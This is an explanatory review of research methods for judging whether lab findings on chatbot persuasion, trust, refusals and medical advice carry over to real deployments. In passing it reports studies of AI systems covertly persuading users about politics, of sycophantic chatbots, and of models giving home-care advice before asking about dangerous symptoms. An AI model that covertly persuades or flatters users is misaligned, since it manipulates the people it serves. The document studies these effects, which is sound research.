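# Do laboratory findings on human–AI interaction hold up in real deployments?

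## Laboratory studies, field experiments and usage data

Research on human–AI interaction examines how people respond to AI systems, especially chatbots, including whether talking to one changes their minds or calms them down, and whether they take its advice or accept its refusals. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, in which researchers recruit people, assign them a task or a conversation and measure the result. The term here includes online survey experiments. Readers of these studies usually want to know what happens in deployment, when people use a released AI system for their own purposes.

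Laboratory and field results can differ greatly. Simon (2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*) reports that paid participants who argue politics with a chatbot shift their views by about 10 points on a 0–100 scale. Tadepalli (2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*) looked for the same influence outside the lab and found no evidence of it. Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) found that one assigned conversation shifted views about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion during everyday use.

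Part of the explanation is that each kind of study can observe different things. For example, the evidence is mixed on whether a chatbot's tone changes whether people follow its advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on how people check chatbot answers, cites a study in which warmth did not increase people's acceptance of chatbots, although people saw warmer chatbots as less risky. It also cites a study in which people were more forgiving of errors when the chatbot was more human-like.

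### Laboratory studies

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment with 407 people. Participants read about an invented city, Harborview, which faced worsening floods, and about experts who recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. Each participant decided whether to approve that budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. The assistant was either warm, praising participants' questions and using emoji, or neutral. Some warm and some neutral assistants also tied their explanations to the participant's job or hobbies. All four versions made the same arguments.

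Participants were randomly assigned to one version or the other, which justifies drawing conclusions about causes. If a coin toss assigns each of 400 people to a group, stubborn people will be split about evenly between the two groups. If the groups then behave differently, the explanation is either the tone or chance, and statistics can estimate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference that large.

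In the laboratory, a warm tone alone made the assistant less persuasive, as measured by how far people's confidence in the experts moved. Adding personal references offset this loss. However, the share of people who changed their decision did not differ detectably between versions. A researcher who had measured only confidence would have reported that tone matters and missed this result.

Most participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, whichever assistant they met. The assistants may have had a large influence, but all four groups talked to one, so the study can't show how many people would have switched without it. Measuring that requires a control group, which goes through the same study without the thing being tested. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) had one. Its 572 participants included people who entered a lottery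 for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but comparison with the group that talked to nobody showed that neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

The main advantage of a laboratory study is control over the conversation, but with generative AI that control is incomplete. Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, point out that the same prompt can produce different replies, so two participants in the same condition may have had different conversations. Yazan and colleagues dealt with this by giving their assistant a fixed answer template. Other researchers simulate the AI entirely, as did about a third of the studies covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026),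 a review of how people rely on AI. Simulation makes comparisons cleaner, but it also makes the study less like real use.

Laboratory studies can't show what people do when the question is their own. Harborview is fictional, so participants had not sought advice about flood barriers, and the answer had no effect on their taxes or basements. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Long-term Measurements* that participants may behave differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations. Some studies get closer to real use by letting people bring their own concerns. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites one in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and afterwards reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships, though the only evidence that they followed it is self-reported.

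External validity is how far a study's result holds for other people, systems, outcomes and settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for randomised studies, recommends reading any single study as information about one configuration of model, task and participants. That seems about the right way to read the Harborview result.

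### Field experiments

A field experiment randomly assigns people to versions of a product, as a laboratory experiment would, but lets them use it as they normally do instead of giving them a task. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports one on Tern, a travel-planning site with a chatbot that edits itineraries and answers questions about destinations. For about five months, the chatbot wrote to some users like a charming hotel concierge, with emoji, and to others in a flat, neutral tone. A third group got the chatbot with no instruction about tone. Nobody told the users that they were in an experiment.

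Clicking through to a suggested restaurant or sight is the closest thing to following advice on such a site, and about 20% of users did so in every group. Paid subscription rates varied more, at 15.1% in the enthusiastic group, 14.2% in the neutral group and 5.5% in the group with no tone instruction. This pattern is hard to explain by warmth, since the enthusiastic and neutral chatbots did about equally well.

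The finding is also fragile, because the percentages represent only 13, 15 and 5 subscribers. With one more subscriber in the last group, its difference from the enthusiastic group would no longer have been statistically significant by the usual cutoff. The study found no clear difference in clicks, but with about 90 people per group, it could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points.

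The numbers are small because visitors to a deployed system can ignore the chat, whereas nearly all paid participants in a laboratory study use it. Of Tern's 5,212 visitors during the experiment, 670 opened the chat and 282 typed something into it.

Field experiments also need a live product and an owner willing to vary it, which helps explain why they are rare. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of research on robots that use language models, counts 58 laboratory experiments and 17 field deployments, and not every field deployment involves random assignment. The owner's interests probably also shape which outcomes are measured. *Estimating the Impact of "Humanizing" Customer Service Chatbots* reports an earlier field experiment in which a clothing retailer randomly varied how human-like its chatbot was for customers who wanted to sell back used clothes. The outcome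 was whether the deal went through. Companies already count sales, but few have the same reason to find out whether customers felt misled after the chat.

Researchers outside the AI companies can run some field experiments without the companies' cooperation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stay off AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and the longer break left people somewhat less lonely. This design can test the effect of using AI at all, but not the effect of a chatbot's tone. Researchers can also build their own chatbot and have people use it in daily life. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, did this with a WhatsApp exercise coach that came in three levels of empathy. Over six weeks, participants often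 rated the unempathetic version as more engaging and useful, but their step counts rose more on average with the empathetic ones. With only 13 participants, the study is at best a hint that asking people which tone works on them may give the wrong answer.

Real products generate many outcomes, and the more of them researchers compare, the more likely it is that at least one will differ by chance. Jirpongopas and colleagues, for example, compared the length and number of users' messages, subscriptions, clicks and 28 categories of words. The standard protection is preregistration, in which researchers put on record, before seeing any data, which outcome is the main one and how they will analyse it. A team that has registered a comparison of link clicks between enthusiastic and neutral conditions cannot quietly present message length as its main finding if clicks don't differ.

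### Usage data

Usage data are records of conversations that real users had for their own purposes, analysed without random assignment. A dataset can include millions of conversations. To study tone, an analyst might score every AI reply for warmth and then look for signs that the user took the advice, such as a later message reporting how it went.

Even if users did take more advice in the warm conversations, the chatbot's tone might not be the reason, because chatbots adapt to the person typing. Friendly users may well draw friendlier replies, and so may desperate ones, and both might have been readier to take advice in the first place. The records alone cannot separate the effect of the tone from the effect of the user, however many conversations they include.

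Usage logs are also incomplete. Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues (2026) note in *HARP* that transcripts omit messages a user typed and deleted, as well as long pauses before sending. Transcripts also end when the user closes the window, which for most advice is before its results are known. Companies hold most of the data privately, so outside researchers often work from transcripts that users have published or donated.

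What usage data do well is describe. Zhao and colleagues cite a classification of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance made up 28.8% of use, while relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Someone reading a laboratory study in which every participant discusses a breakup should know that the study covers a small corner of what people do with chatbots. (A small corner of a very widely used product still holds a lot of people.)

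Mitchell and colleagues use "field studies" for observational work of this kind, so the term can mislead. It is worth checking whether a "field" result comes from a randomised study before relying on it.

### Units of effect

A difference in percentage points is one percentage minus another. Tern's subscription rates of 15.1% and 5.5% differ by 9.6 percentage points, although the higher rate is nearly three times the lower.

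Persuasion researchers also use percentage points to report changes in average ratings. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage-point scale, and the effect was the difference in average rating between people who had the persuasive conversation and a control group. An average shift of 10 points on such a scale could mean that everybody changed their rating a little or that a few people changed theirs a lot. On a yes-or-no question, a shift of 10 percentage points means that ten more people in every hundred gave the other answer, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

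Researchers can compare effects measured on different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how widely they spread around their average. But an effect expressed this way can look bigger just because the researchers recruited a more uniform group. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week experiment on flattering chatbots, reports one difference of 0.37 points on a 7-point scale, or 0.19 standard deviations, which implies a spread of about two points. If the participants had been more alike, with a spread of one point, the same difference would have been 0.37 standard deviations.

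Standard deviations also don't convert to percentage points at a fixed rate. Kalla's two effects were 0.36 and 0.034 standard deviations, a ratio of roughly ten to one. On a yes-or-no item, they were 21 and 1 percentage points, a ratio of roughly twenty to one.

### Persuasion, trust, refusals and de-escalation

Persuasion is a change in attitude caused by a message. Researchers usually measure it by asking people about their attitude before and after the message, or by comparing people who got the message with people who didn't.

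Trust is an attitude, the belief that one can safely depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is acting on the system's output. In the Harborview study, trust predicted reliance, so a questionnaire can sometimes stand in for observing what people do. But participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly relied on the assistant more without trusting it more.

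A refusal is a reply in which the chatbot declines all or part of a request. A user accepts a refusal by letting it stand, rather than rewording the request until it gets through or taking it to another system. Laboratory studies tend to measure acceptance with a rating of how reasonable the refusal seemed. In usage data, the measure is re-engagement, meaning whether the user carries on with the chatbot after the reply. Neither measures acceptance completely, since a user may leave even after a refusal they found reasonable, or may stay despite resenting it because the rest of their work is in that chat.

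De-escalation means lowering a person's anger, hostility or distress during a conversation. Soothing words from a chatbot are not evidence that this has happened. University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) describes three customer service experiments in which a chatbot's expressions of empathy could worsen customers' reactions after a service failure. A test that scored only the kindness of the chatbot's replies would have passed the empathetic version even though it made people angrier.

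### What "holding up" can mean

A laboratory result might hold up in deployment in the direction of the effect, its size, or the order of the conditions.

The direction of a laboratory effect is the easiest part to reproduce. Its size is hard to reproduce even in the laboratory. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that when other researchers reanalyse a study's data, 74% of reanalyses reach the same conclusion, but only 34% closely match the original estimate. When researchers repeat studies with new participants, the effects are typically less than half as large as the first time. A forecast for deployment has to allow for that shrinkage, and also for people who never have the kind of conversation studied.

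Whether the direction, size or ranking of effects needs to hold up depends on the decision. Anyone estimating the danger to an election needs the size. A product team choosing between two tones can tolerate a large error in size if the ranking is right, but the ranking can reverse even when both effects keep their direction. Suppose a warm chatbot shifts people's views by 12 points in the laboratory and a neutral one by 8, but in deployment the warm one shifts them by 1 point and the neutral one by 2. Both still persuade, but a company that released the neutral version to influence its users less has chosen the wrong one.

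## How to turn a laboratory result into a prediction about deployment

A prediction about deployment starts with a record of what the researchers varied in the laboratory study, whom they recruited, which system they used and which outcome they measured. A headline such as "warm chatbots are less persuasive" leaves out most of these details.

The Harborview study, for instance, compared versions of an assistant that all argued the same side in different tones. Its result can inform a choice of tone, but it doesn't show how much an assistant influences people's decisions.

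### Comparing the study with the deployment

Methodologists distinguish four dimensions on which a result can fail to carry over: people, treatments, outcomes and settings. The treatment is whatever the researchers gave to one group and withheld from another, so in a chatbot study it includes the chatbot itself. Suppose a company has read the Harborview result and is about to give its general-purpose assistant a warmer tone.

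| Dimension | Harborview study | The company's release |
|---|---|---|
| People | 407 recruited participants | Anyone who uses the assistant, including people in distress |
| Treatment | A warm or neutral assistant with a fixed answer template, arguing against experts | A warm assistant whose replies vary and which mostly isn't arguing for anything |
| Outcome | Confidence in the experts and a budget decision, after one chat | What users do about their health, money or vote over months |
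| Setting | An assigned chat about an invented city | Chats that users start themselves, about their own affairs |

Differences between a study's participants and a product's users are the easiest to correct for, provided the study included enough people of each kind. Suppose a conversation shifts people under 40 by 12 points and older people by 4. If three quarters of the participants are under 40, the study reports an average of 10 points. If only a quarter of the product's users are under 40, the same effects average 6 points. The correction works only if the researchers recorded whatever makes people respond differently, and they will usually have asked about age but perhaps not about loneliness.

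Reweighting can't correct for a condition that every participant shared. If everyone in the study was calm, the data contain nothing about angry users, so the forecaster needs to use another study or rely on judgement.

Treatments can differ even when the product's name stays the same, because companies replace the underlying models. A paper may well describe a model that the company has already retired. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that findings about fast-changing things lose value with age, and that social scientists should treat this as a problem of external validity. Munger was writing about the internet, but the argument applies at least as well to chatbots.

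Outcomes need the same scrutiny, because an effect on a narrow measure can shrink or disappear on a broader one. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) draws on 123 randomised trials of nudges, which are attempts to change behaviour, such as reminders or simpler letters, that leave people's options and financial incentives alone. It finds smaller effects on broader outcome measures, and also among people who had little motivation to begin with. Similarly, a chatbot's refusal might end one conversation but send the user to another company's system, and the refusal would look successful in a study that recorded only the first conversation.

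### Forced exposure

Most laboratory studies of chatbots use forced exposure, where participants must have the conversation that the researchers are testing. This is a sensible way to measure how a conversation affects the people who have it (the effect among the exposed), but it doesn't show how many people would have ignored the chatbot, closed the window or never raised the subject.

Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, tested how much the difference matters for newspapers. They randomly assigned half of 12,000 registered voters around Tallahassee, Florida, to a laboratory experiment and the other half to a field experiment. People who came to the laboratory got $30. Some read four newspaper stories about state politics, all with negative coverage of Governor Rick Scott, and then answered a questionnaire.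 The others answered it without reading anything. In the field experiment, half of the households got a free month of the Sunday paper, which carried the same stories. Everyone in the field experiment got the questionnaire by post just over a week after the first free paper.

In the laboratory, 32% of the control group approved of the governor, compared with 23% of the people who had read the stories. In the field, approval was 26% without the free paper and 27% with it. Six of the 17 questions showed a statistically significant effect in the laboratory, but none of those six did in the field.

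The evidence is less clear than those figures suggest. Only 417 people came to the laboratory, and 1,135 returned the postal survey. The difference between the laboratory and field effects was statistically significant on only four questions, three of them by a lenient standard that one or two of 17 comparisons would be expected to meet by chance. Averaged over all the questions, though, effects were about 3 percentage points larger in the laboratory than in the field. The difference was largest on questions that the stories dealt with directly, where participants can most easily guess what the researchers are looking for.

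Forced exposure is one of several reasons for such a gap. Jerit and colleagues point out that a laboratory also has few distractions, that participants know researchers are studying them, and that they answer questions within minutes. The Tallahassee data allow a rough check on the role of time. Among people who returned the postal survey in the first week, three of the four significant gaps were no longer significant. Fading effects could explain this, but people chose when to reply, and cutting the sample to 448 would have made any gap harder to detect.

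### The prediction chain

The losses between laboratory and deployment can be written as a multiplication:

population effect = share who meet the situation × share who engage × effect among the exposed × fraction that remains

The population effect is the average change across everyone who could have had the conversation, including people who never did. The share who engage is the fraction of people who encounter the situation, not of all users, who go on to engage. The last factor is the fraction of the laboratory effect that remains when people pay ordinary attention and time has passed.

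The figures in this example are invented. A laboratory study finds that talking to a chatbot about a ballot measure shifts people's views by 10 points on a 0–100 scale. After release, 5% of users bring up the ballot measure, and 40% of those have a real exchange about it. Distraction and the weeks that pass before the vote halve the effect.

10 points × 5% × 40% × one half = 0.1 point

If the product has a million users, 50,000 of them bring up the measure and 20,000 have the conversation. Those 20,000 shift by 5 points on average and the rest don't shift at all, so the average across all users is 0.1 point. A forecast should give both the 0.1-point average and the 5-point shift among 2% of users, because the average alone hides a noticeable change in that group.

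The prediction should also include a range, because every factor is uncertain and the errors multiply. Two sets of guesses, neither of them absurd, can give very different results. A pessimist about persuasion might multiply 5 points by 2%, 20% and 25%, which gives 0.005 points. Someone else might multiply 10 points by 10%, 60% and 75%, which gives 0.45 points, 90 times as much.

The two shares are usually the easiest factors to measure, since a company can count them in its usage data, and they can be very small. On Tern, the travel-planning site, about 5% of visitors typed anything into the chat. The fraction of the effect that remains is harder to measure because it requires going back to the same people later.

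Some study results already include part of the multiplication. The Tallahassee field result covers every household that was due to get the free paper, whether or not anyone read it, so multiplying it by the share of people who read newspapers would adjust for non-readers twice. Similarly, when a laboratory study questions people again after a month, the later result already reflects a month of fading, so the last factor should cover only inattention and any further fading.

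### When deployment is worse than the laboratory

Every factor in the chain except the laboratory effect is a fraction, so multiplying them can only shrink the laboratory result. But real deployments can be worse than the laboratory, for reasons the multiplication leaves out.

Repeated exposure may change the size of an effect. Many laboratory participants have a single conversation, while a user may have hundreds. In the ballot example, each conversation leaves a shift of 5 points. If these shifts added up, four conversations would move someone 20 points, twice what the laboratory found. The total might level off instead, since people may take in most of an argument the first time they hear it. A one-session study can't show which of these happens.

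Effects can also spread to people who never talked to the chatbot, because users repeat what they have heard. The chain leaves out these effects. If each of the 20,000 users in the example shifted ten friends by half a point each, a tenth of the user's own 5-point shift, the total effect would double.

A field experiment can miss part of a chatbot's effect if participants talk to each other. *Reddit Conversation Laboratory*, a guide to software for running chatbot experiments on Reddit, warns that online participants can easily discuss their experiences and influence each other's responses. If people who used a persuasive chatbot sway people in the control group, opinions shift in both groups. The measured difference between the groups then shrinks even as the chatbot's total effect grows.

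Harm concentrated in a few users is probably the most worrying case for safety. Suppose (these figures are invented too) that a conversation with a chatbot raises distress by 10 points in one person in ten and has no effect on the rest. A laboratory study that assigns everybody a conversation will find an average rise of 1 point. After release, 80% of the vulnerable people have this kind of conversation, but only 10% of the others do. That makes 17% of the population, so the chain predicts an average rise of 0.17 points across the population, before any allowance for fading. The true figure is 0.8 points, because the people it harms are more likely to have the conversation, which makes the average rise among those who have it 4.7 points instead of 1.

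Working through the chain separately for each group gives the right answer here, but it requires a study large enough to tell the groups apart. If the harm affects one person in ten thousand, a study of ordinary size would probably not include anyone it affects.

### How laboratory results have held up in other fields

Few researchers have run matched laboratory and field studies of chatbots. A forecaster therefore has to use base rates (records of how similar forecasts turned out) from other fields, of which psychology has the longest record.

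Gregory Mitchell's *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012) gathered 217 comparisons of laboratory and field results from 82 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. In 30 of the comparisons, the field result was the opposite of the laboratory result, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. Most of these reversals came from social psychology. This is a concern for forecasts of how people will respond to chatbots, because persuasion, trust and anger are standard topics in that field. Large laboratory effects held up more reliably than medium and small ones.

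Mitchell also calculated the correlation between laboratory and field effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that the correlation was 0.71 overall, 0.89 for industrial and organisational psychology (the study of people at work) and 0.53 for social psychology. Mitchell suggested that the two fields may differ because psychologists who study work try to bring the workplace into the laboratory, while social psychologists more often try to produce the right feeling by artificial means. If so, a chatbot study in which people use the real product for a real task deserves more weight than one built on an imaginary scenario. But this explanation is a conjecture, and Mitchell called for more research into the cause.

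Even in research on work, laboratory and field results may not match as closely as 0.89 implies. Vanhove and Harms (2015), in *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science*, compared 203 pairs of pooled laboratory and field results on work-related topics. Ranked by size, the laboratory and field effects had a correlation of only 0.61. The average relationship was also a little over half as strong in the field, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.25 in the laboratory. Laboratory and field effects were closer in size when the outcome was an attitude, which is mildly encouraging for persuasion research, although these were attitudes related to work.

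Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, used a stricter test, including only laboratory experiments that researchers had explicitly paired with a field experiment. They found 12 such pairs among about 80 articles and manuscripts. The review appeared in a political science journal, but most of the pairs concern economic behaviour, such as taking bribes or splitting a restaurant bill. Only two are about political communication, including the Tallahassee study.

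The 12 pairs of studies yielded 21 pairs of effects, with a rank correlation of 0.73. That is surprisingly high for such varied studies, with typical groups of about 40 people. Sampling noise tends to lower a correlation, so Coppock and Green also estimated the underlying correlation, using a slightly different measure. Their first estimate was 0.80. *Errata on Coppock and Green (2015)* lowers it to 0.73 and leaves the original rank correlation unchanged.

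There are reasons to discount Coppock and Green's correlation between laboratory and field results. Their main calculation included only one of the 17 Tallahassee questions, to keep that study from dominating. With all 17, the correlation falls to 0.56. Researchers measured the outcome immediately in all 12 laboratory studies and nine of the field studies, so the correlation is a poor guide to effects weeks later, when they may have faded. Selective reporting could also have inflated the correlation. In a made-up example Coppock and Green give with eight pairs of experiments, leaving out two pairs raises the correlation from 0.14 to 0.76.

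Field effects can be much smaller than laboratory effects even when the two are highly correlated, which matters for forecasting. If every field effect were exactly a tenth of its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would still be 1.

### Publication bias

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared the size of nudges' effects in academic journals and in government programmes. The outcome was take-up, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, such as getting a vaccine or paying a fine on time. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and by 1.4 points in 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services.

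The sixfold difference in effect size is between published studies and large-scale programmes, both made up of randomised trials, so it isn't evidence that effects shrink that much outside the laboratory. A big difference between the two sets is which trials they include. The nudge units recorded every trial they ran, while the journal sample contains only trials that someone chose to write up and an editor chose to publish.

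This selection inflates the average most when studies are small. In an earlier working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report a median group size of 484 people for the nudges in journals and 10,006 for those in the nudge units. They calculate that the median published nudge needed a true effect of 6.3 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which implies that the estimate had to reach roughly 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect of a nudge is 2 points, a trial of that size will get a significant positive result only when its estimate is, by chance, more than double the true effect. When researchers publish mainly significant results, the published average is far too high, even if every trial was honest and well run.

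DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials without a significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of publication. In their working paper, they concluded that this bias, made worse by small samples, could account for the whole gap between the effects reported in journals and those found in government trials. In the published version, they attribute about 70% of the gap to this bias and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves. On that estimate, about 5 of the 7.3 points that seem to disappear at scale are an artifact of publication bias.

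Experts tend to overestimate effects in deployment. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect in the nudge units, the median forecast was 4 percentage points, nearly three times the actual effect. Practitioners who work on nudges came much closer, with a median of 1.95 points.

### Using the base rates for chatbots

These records help correct different parts of the chain. Publication bias affects the laboratory effect, so the discount for it comes before any multiplication. A small experiment with many outcomes and no preregistration might call for a cut of half or more. A large preregistered one needs a much smaller cut, although a reader should still check whether similar studies went unpublished. The Tallahassee comparison applies to the later factors, because its field result already includes the effects of people who never read the paper, ordinary attention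 and the passage of time.

Mitchell's figure of one in seven is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that an effect reverses in deployment. The chance is probably higher for a small effect on trust or anger.

None of these figures come from chatbots, so a forecast based on them could be too high or too low. A chatbot's effects might hold up better in ordinary use than a newspaper story's, because a chatbot can answer each user's objections. But a laboratory participant may sit through a long argument that a user at home would cut short with a new question. People who choose to talk to a chatbot may also respond differently from people whom researchers assign to one. Mitchell advised taking external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting", and an average borrowed from other research can't replace that assessment.

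A forecaster should therefore replace the borrowed figures as soon as measurements from the product are available. If the company in the ballot example finds after release that 1% of users bring up the measure, not the 5% it assumed, the predicted population effect falls from 0.1 to 0.02 points. If it finds that those users return to the subject every evening, the estimate for one conversation no longer describes the effect on them.

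## Vignettes, paid participants and simulated users as stand-ins for real users

A product has no users before its release, so testing how people will respond to it requires stand-ins. In the least realistic tests, people read about someone else's chat. In others, paid participants act out a scenario, or a language model plays the user. In the most realistic tests, people bring their own problems. Simulated users are hard to rank by realism because they hold an actual conversation with the product but have nothing at stake.

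### Reading about a chat

A vignette is a short description of a situation, often with a transcript or screenshots, that participants read before answering questions about it. Vignettes are cheap, and everyone in a condition sees the same words, whereas a live chatbot's replies can vary between participants.

*Vignettes or Bots* (Schuetzler, Wells and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading about a chatbot gives the same results as talking to one. Participants either read a vignette or chatted with a live bot, with or without cues such as a human name and a typing indicator in each case. The cues made the chatbot seem significantly more human in the vignettes but had no detectable effect in live chat.

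One plausible explanation is that someone reading a vignette has little to judge the chatbot by except its name and typing indicator, while someone talking to it can judge it by its replies. The live groups may also have been too small to detect a weak effect, and a significant result in one format and a non-significant result in the other don't prove that the formats differ. Schuetzler and colleagues call their evidence initial. A designer who had seen only the vignette results would still have expected a human name to matter more than it seems to.

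Vignettes are better suited to finding out what people think of a piece of advice. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared transcripts from two medical chatbots, Verity and Max. They were about evenly split, but people with more education tended to prefer Verity and people with less education tended to prefer Max. Some found Verity "too passive" because advice to rest didn't seem like treatment to them. These reactions are useful to know before release, but they don't show who would actually rest, or whether these people would have described their symptoms well enough to get the advice.

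### Role-playing: the medical-advice trial

In a role-play, participants have to write their own messages. A trial by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, suggests that this can completely change the result.

The researchers used scenarios describing ten medical conditions. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, they first gave the scenarios directly to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were state-of-the-art language models in late 2024. They then randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to use one of those models or to join a control group that could use any other method. Most of the control group used a search engine. Participants said what they thought the medical problem was and what they would do about it, such as calling a doctor or going to urgent care.

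*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMs working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The models alone chose the right action a little over 56% of the time, and people using them about 44%. More than 40% of people using a search engine identified the condition, significantly more than those using the models.

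A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with known answers, couldn't have predicted this, because it gives the model the whole case at once. Participants tended to reveal information bit by bit and sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Their wording also mattered. Two participants described the same scenario, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised getting help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended resting in a dark room.

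Benchmark scores can also change greatly with the answer format, even when no human users are involved. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, re-examined a report that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. They gave other models similar cases in several formats, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. On one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could answer in its own words, and in none of 25 when it had to choose a letter from A to D.

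On the original report's four emergency cases, the format had the opposite effect. Six models' advice was scored as not urgent enough 17% of the time in the original exam-style format and 50% of the time in free text. All the free-text answers scored this way told the patient to see a doctor the same day. Many free-text answers also depended on the patient checking something and reporting back, and a test that stops after one message can't score what happens next.

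The participants in Bean and colleagues' trial were also role-playing, describing headaches they didn't have. Real patients might describe their pain more vividly and ask more questions, or they might be too ill to read a long reply. They don't get a written scenario that lists the relevant symptoms. The trial is strong evidence that the benchmark missed something important, but 34.5% is a poor estimate of how often real patients would identify their condition.

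Hua and colleagues studied how newer models respond when patients don't know which details matter. In July 2026 they tested one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that doctors had written to open vaguely. In one, the patient begins with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin dose, a potentially life-threatening combination.

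In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, this happened in none of the 12 runs. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models immediately asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication.

This was a small demonstration, with scripted patients and one run per model, case and condition. Giving some advice before asking questions isn't always dangerous, and even without the instruction, the models corrected 8 of the 9 unsafe plans that patients mentioned. But the results suggest that better medical knowledge hasn't solved the problem of getting the right facts from a patient.

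### How role-players differ from real users

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison between role-players and real users. The researchers collected 900 conversations that students and other intended users had with 35 educational chatbots. Teachers in higher education had set up the chatbots by writing instructions, for example to tutor physics or answer questions about a syllabus. A language model, which the researchers had checked against human judgements, labelled each conversation for 29 kinds of failure.

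The most common failure, found in 53.8% of the conversations, was skipping a step the teacher had asked for. Incorrect content appeared in only 10.1%, so a test of factual accuracy would have missed most of the failures.

Liu and colleagues also paid 200 American college students to play the intended users of the ten busiest chatbots. Half the students used the original chatbots, and the other half used versions with added instructions meant to prevent the most common failures. The table compares the real conversations with the role-plays on the original chatbots.

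| Failure | Real users | Paid role-players |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Didn't explain what the chatbot was for | 33.4% | 6.9% |
| Gave too much information at once | 27.1% | 39.7% |
| Asked too many questions at once | 21.1% | 27.7% |
| Broke a restriction set by the teacher | 16.6% | 12.1% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% | 10.3% |

The comparison is rough because the real conversations cover 35 chatbots and the role-plays only ten. Liu and colleagues also gave the ten chatbots equal weight in the role-play figures, while five chatbots account for more than half of the real conversations. But some of the differences make sense given how the role-play worked. Participants read a card describing the chatbot before they started, which may have changed how they opened the conversation. They also had to stay for at least three minutes, which gave the chatbot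 more time to overload them. Half of the real conversations lasted 3.2 minutes or less, so the minimum ruled out many of the short visits real users make.

Among role-players, the added instructions cut the average number of these six failures per conversation from 1.41 to 0.49, a drop of 65%. Real users meet the failures in different proportions, but this hardly changes the estimated benefit. If each failure became rarer by the same proportion for them as it did for role-players, their total would fall by about 64%. It remains uncertain whether the instructions would work as well with students who are tired, in a hurry or trying to get the chatbot to do their homework.

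The chatbots' authors also stand in for real users, since they usually try a product before anyone else does. In the EduWild data, their test conversations had a median length of 1.3 minutes, and they returned to a conversation after a break of more than half an hour 3.2% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the intended users. An author's quick check is unlikely to find a problem that appears when a student returns to an assignment the next day.

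Paid participants also have different motives from real users. Liu and colleagues paid $3 for a conversation, plus up to $3 more for engaging deeply, while a real student has an assignment to finish. Persuasion studies have a similar problem, because they pay for attention that a real user might not give. Haduong (2025) argues in *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions* that people behave more realistically when a task absorbs them and they care about it for its own sake. Simple changes can help, such as turning a team problem into a game, recruiting people who already know the subject, or adding the pressure to perform that most laboratory studies leave out. These changes don't give participants a real deadline or illness, but may make them less likely to rush through the task.

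### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a person in a test. The tester gives it a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes, and it talks to the product until it reaches the goal or gives up. Simulated users are appealing because testers can run thousands of these conversations overnight at little cost. Several studies from 2026 compare simulated users with people.

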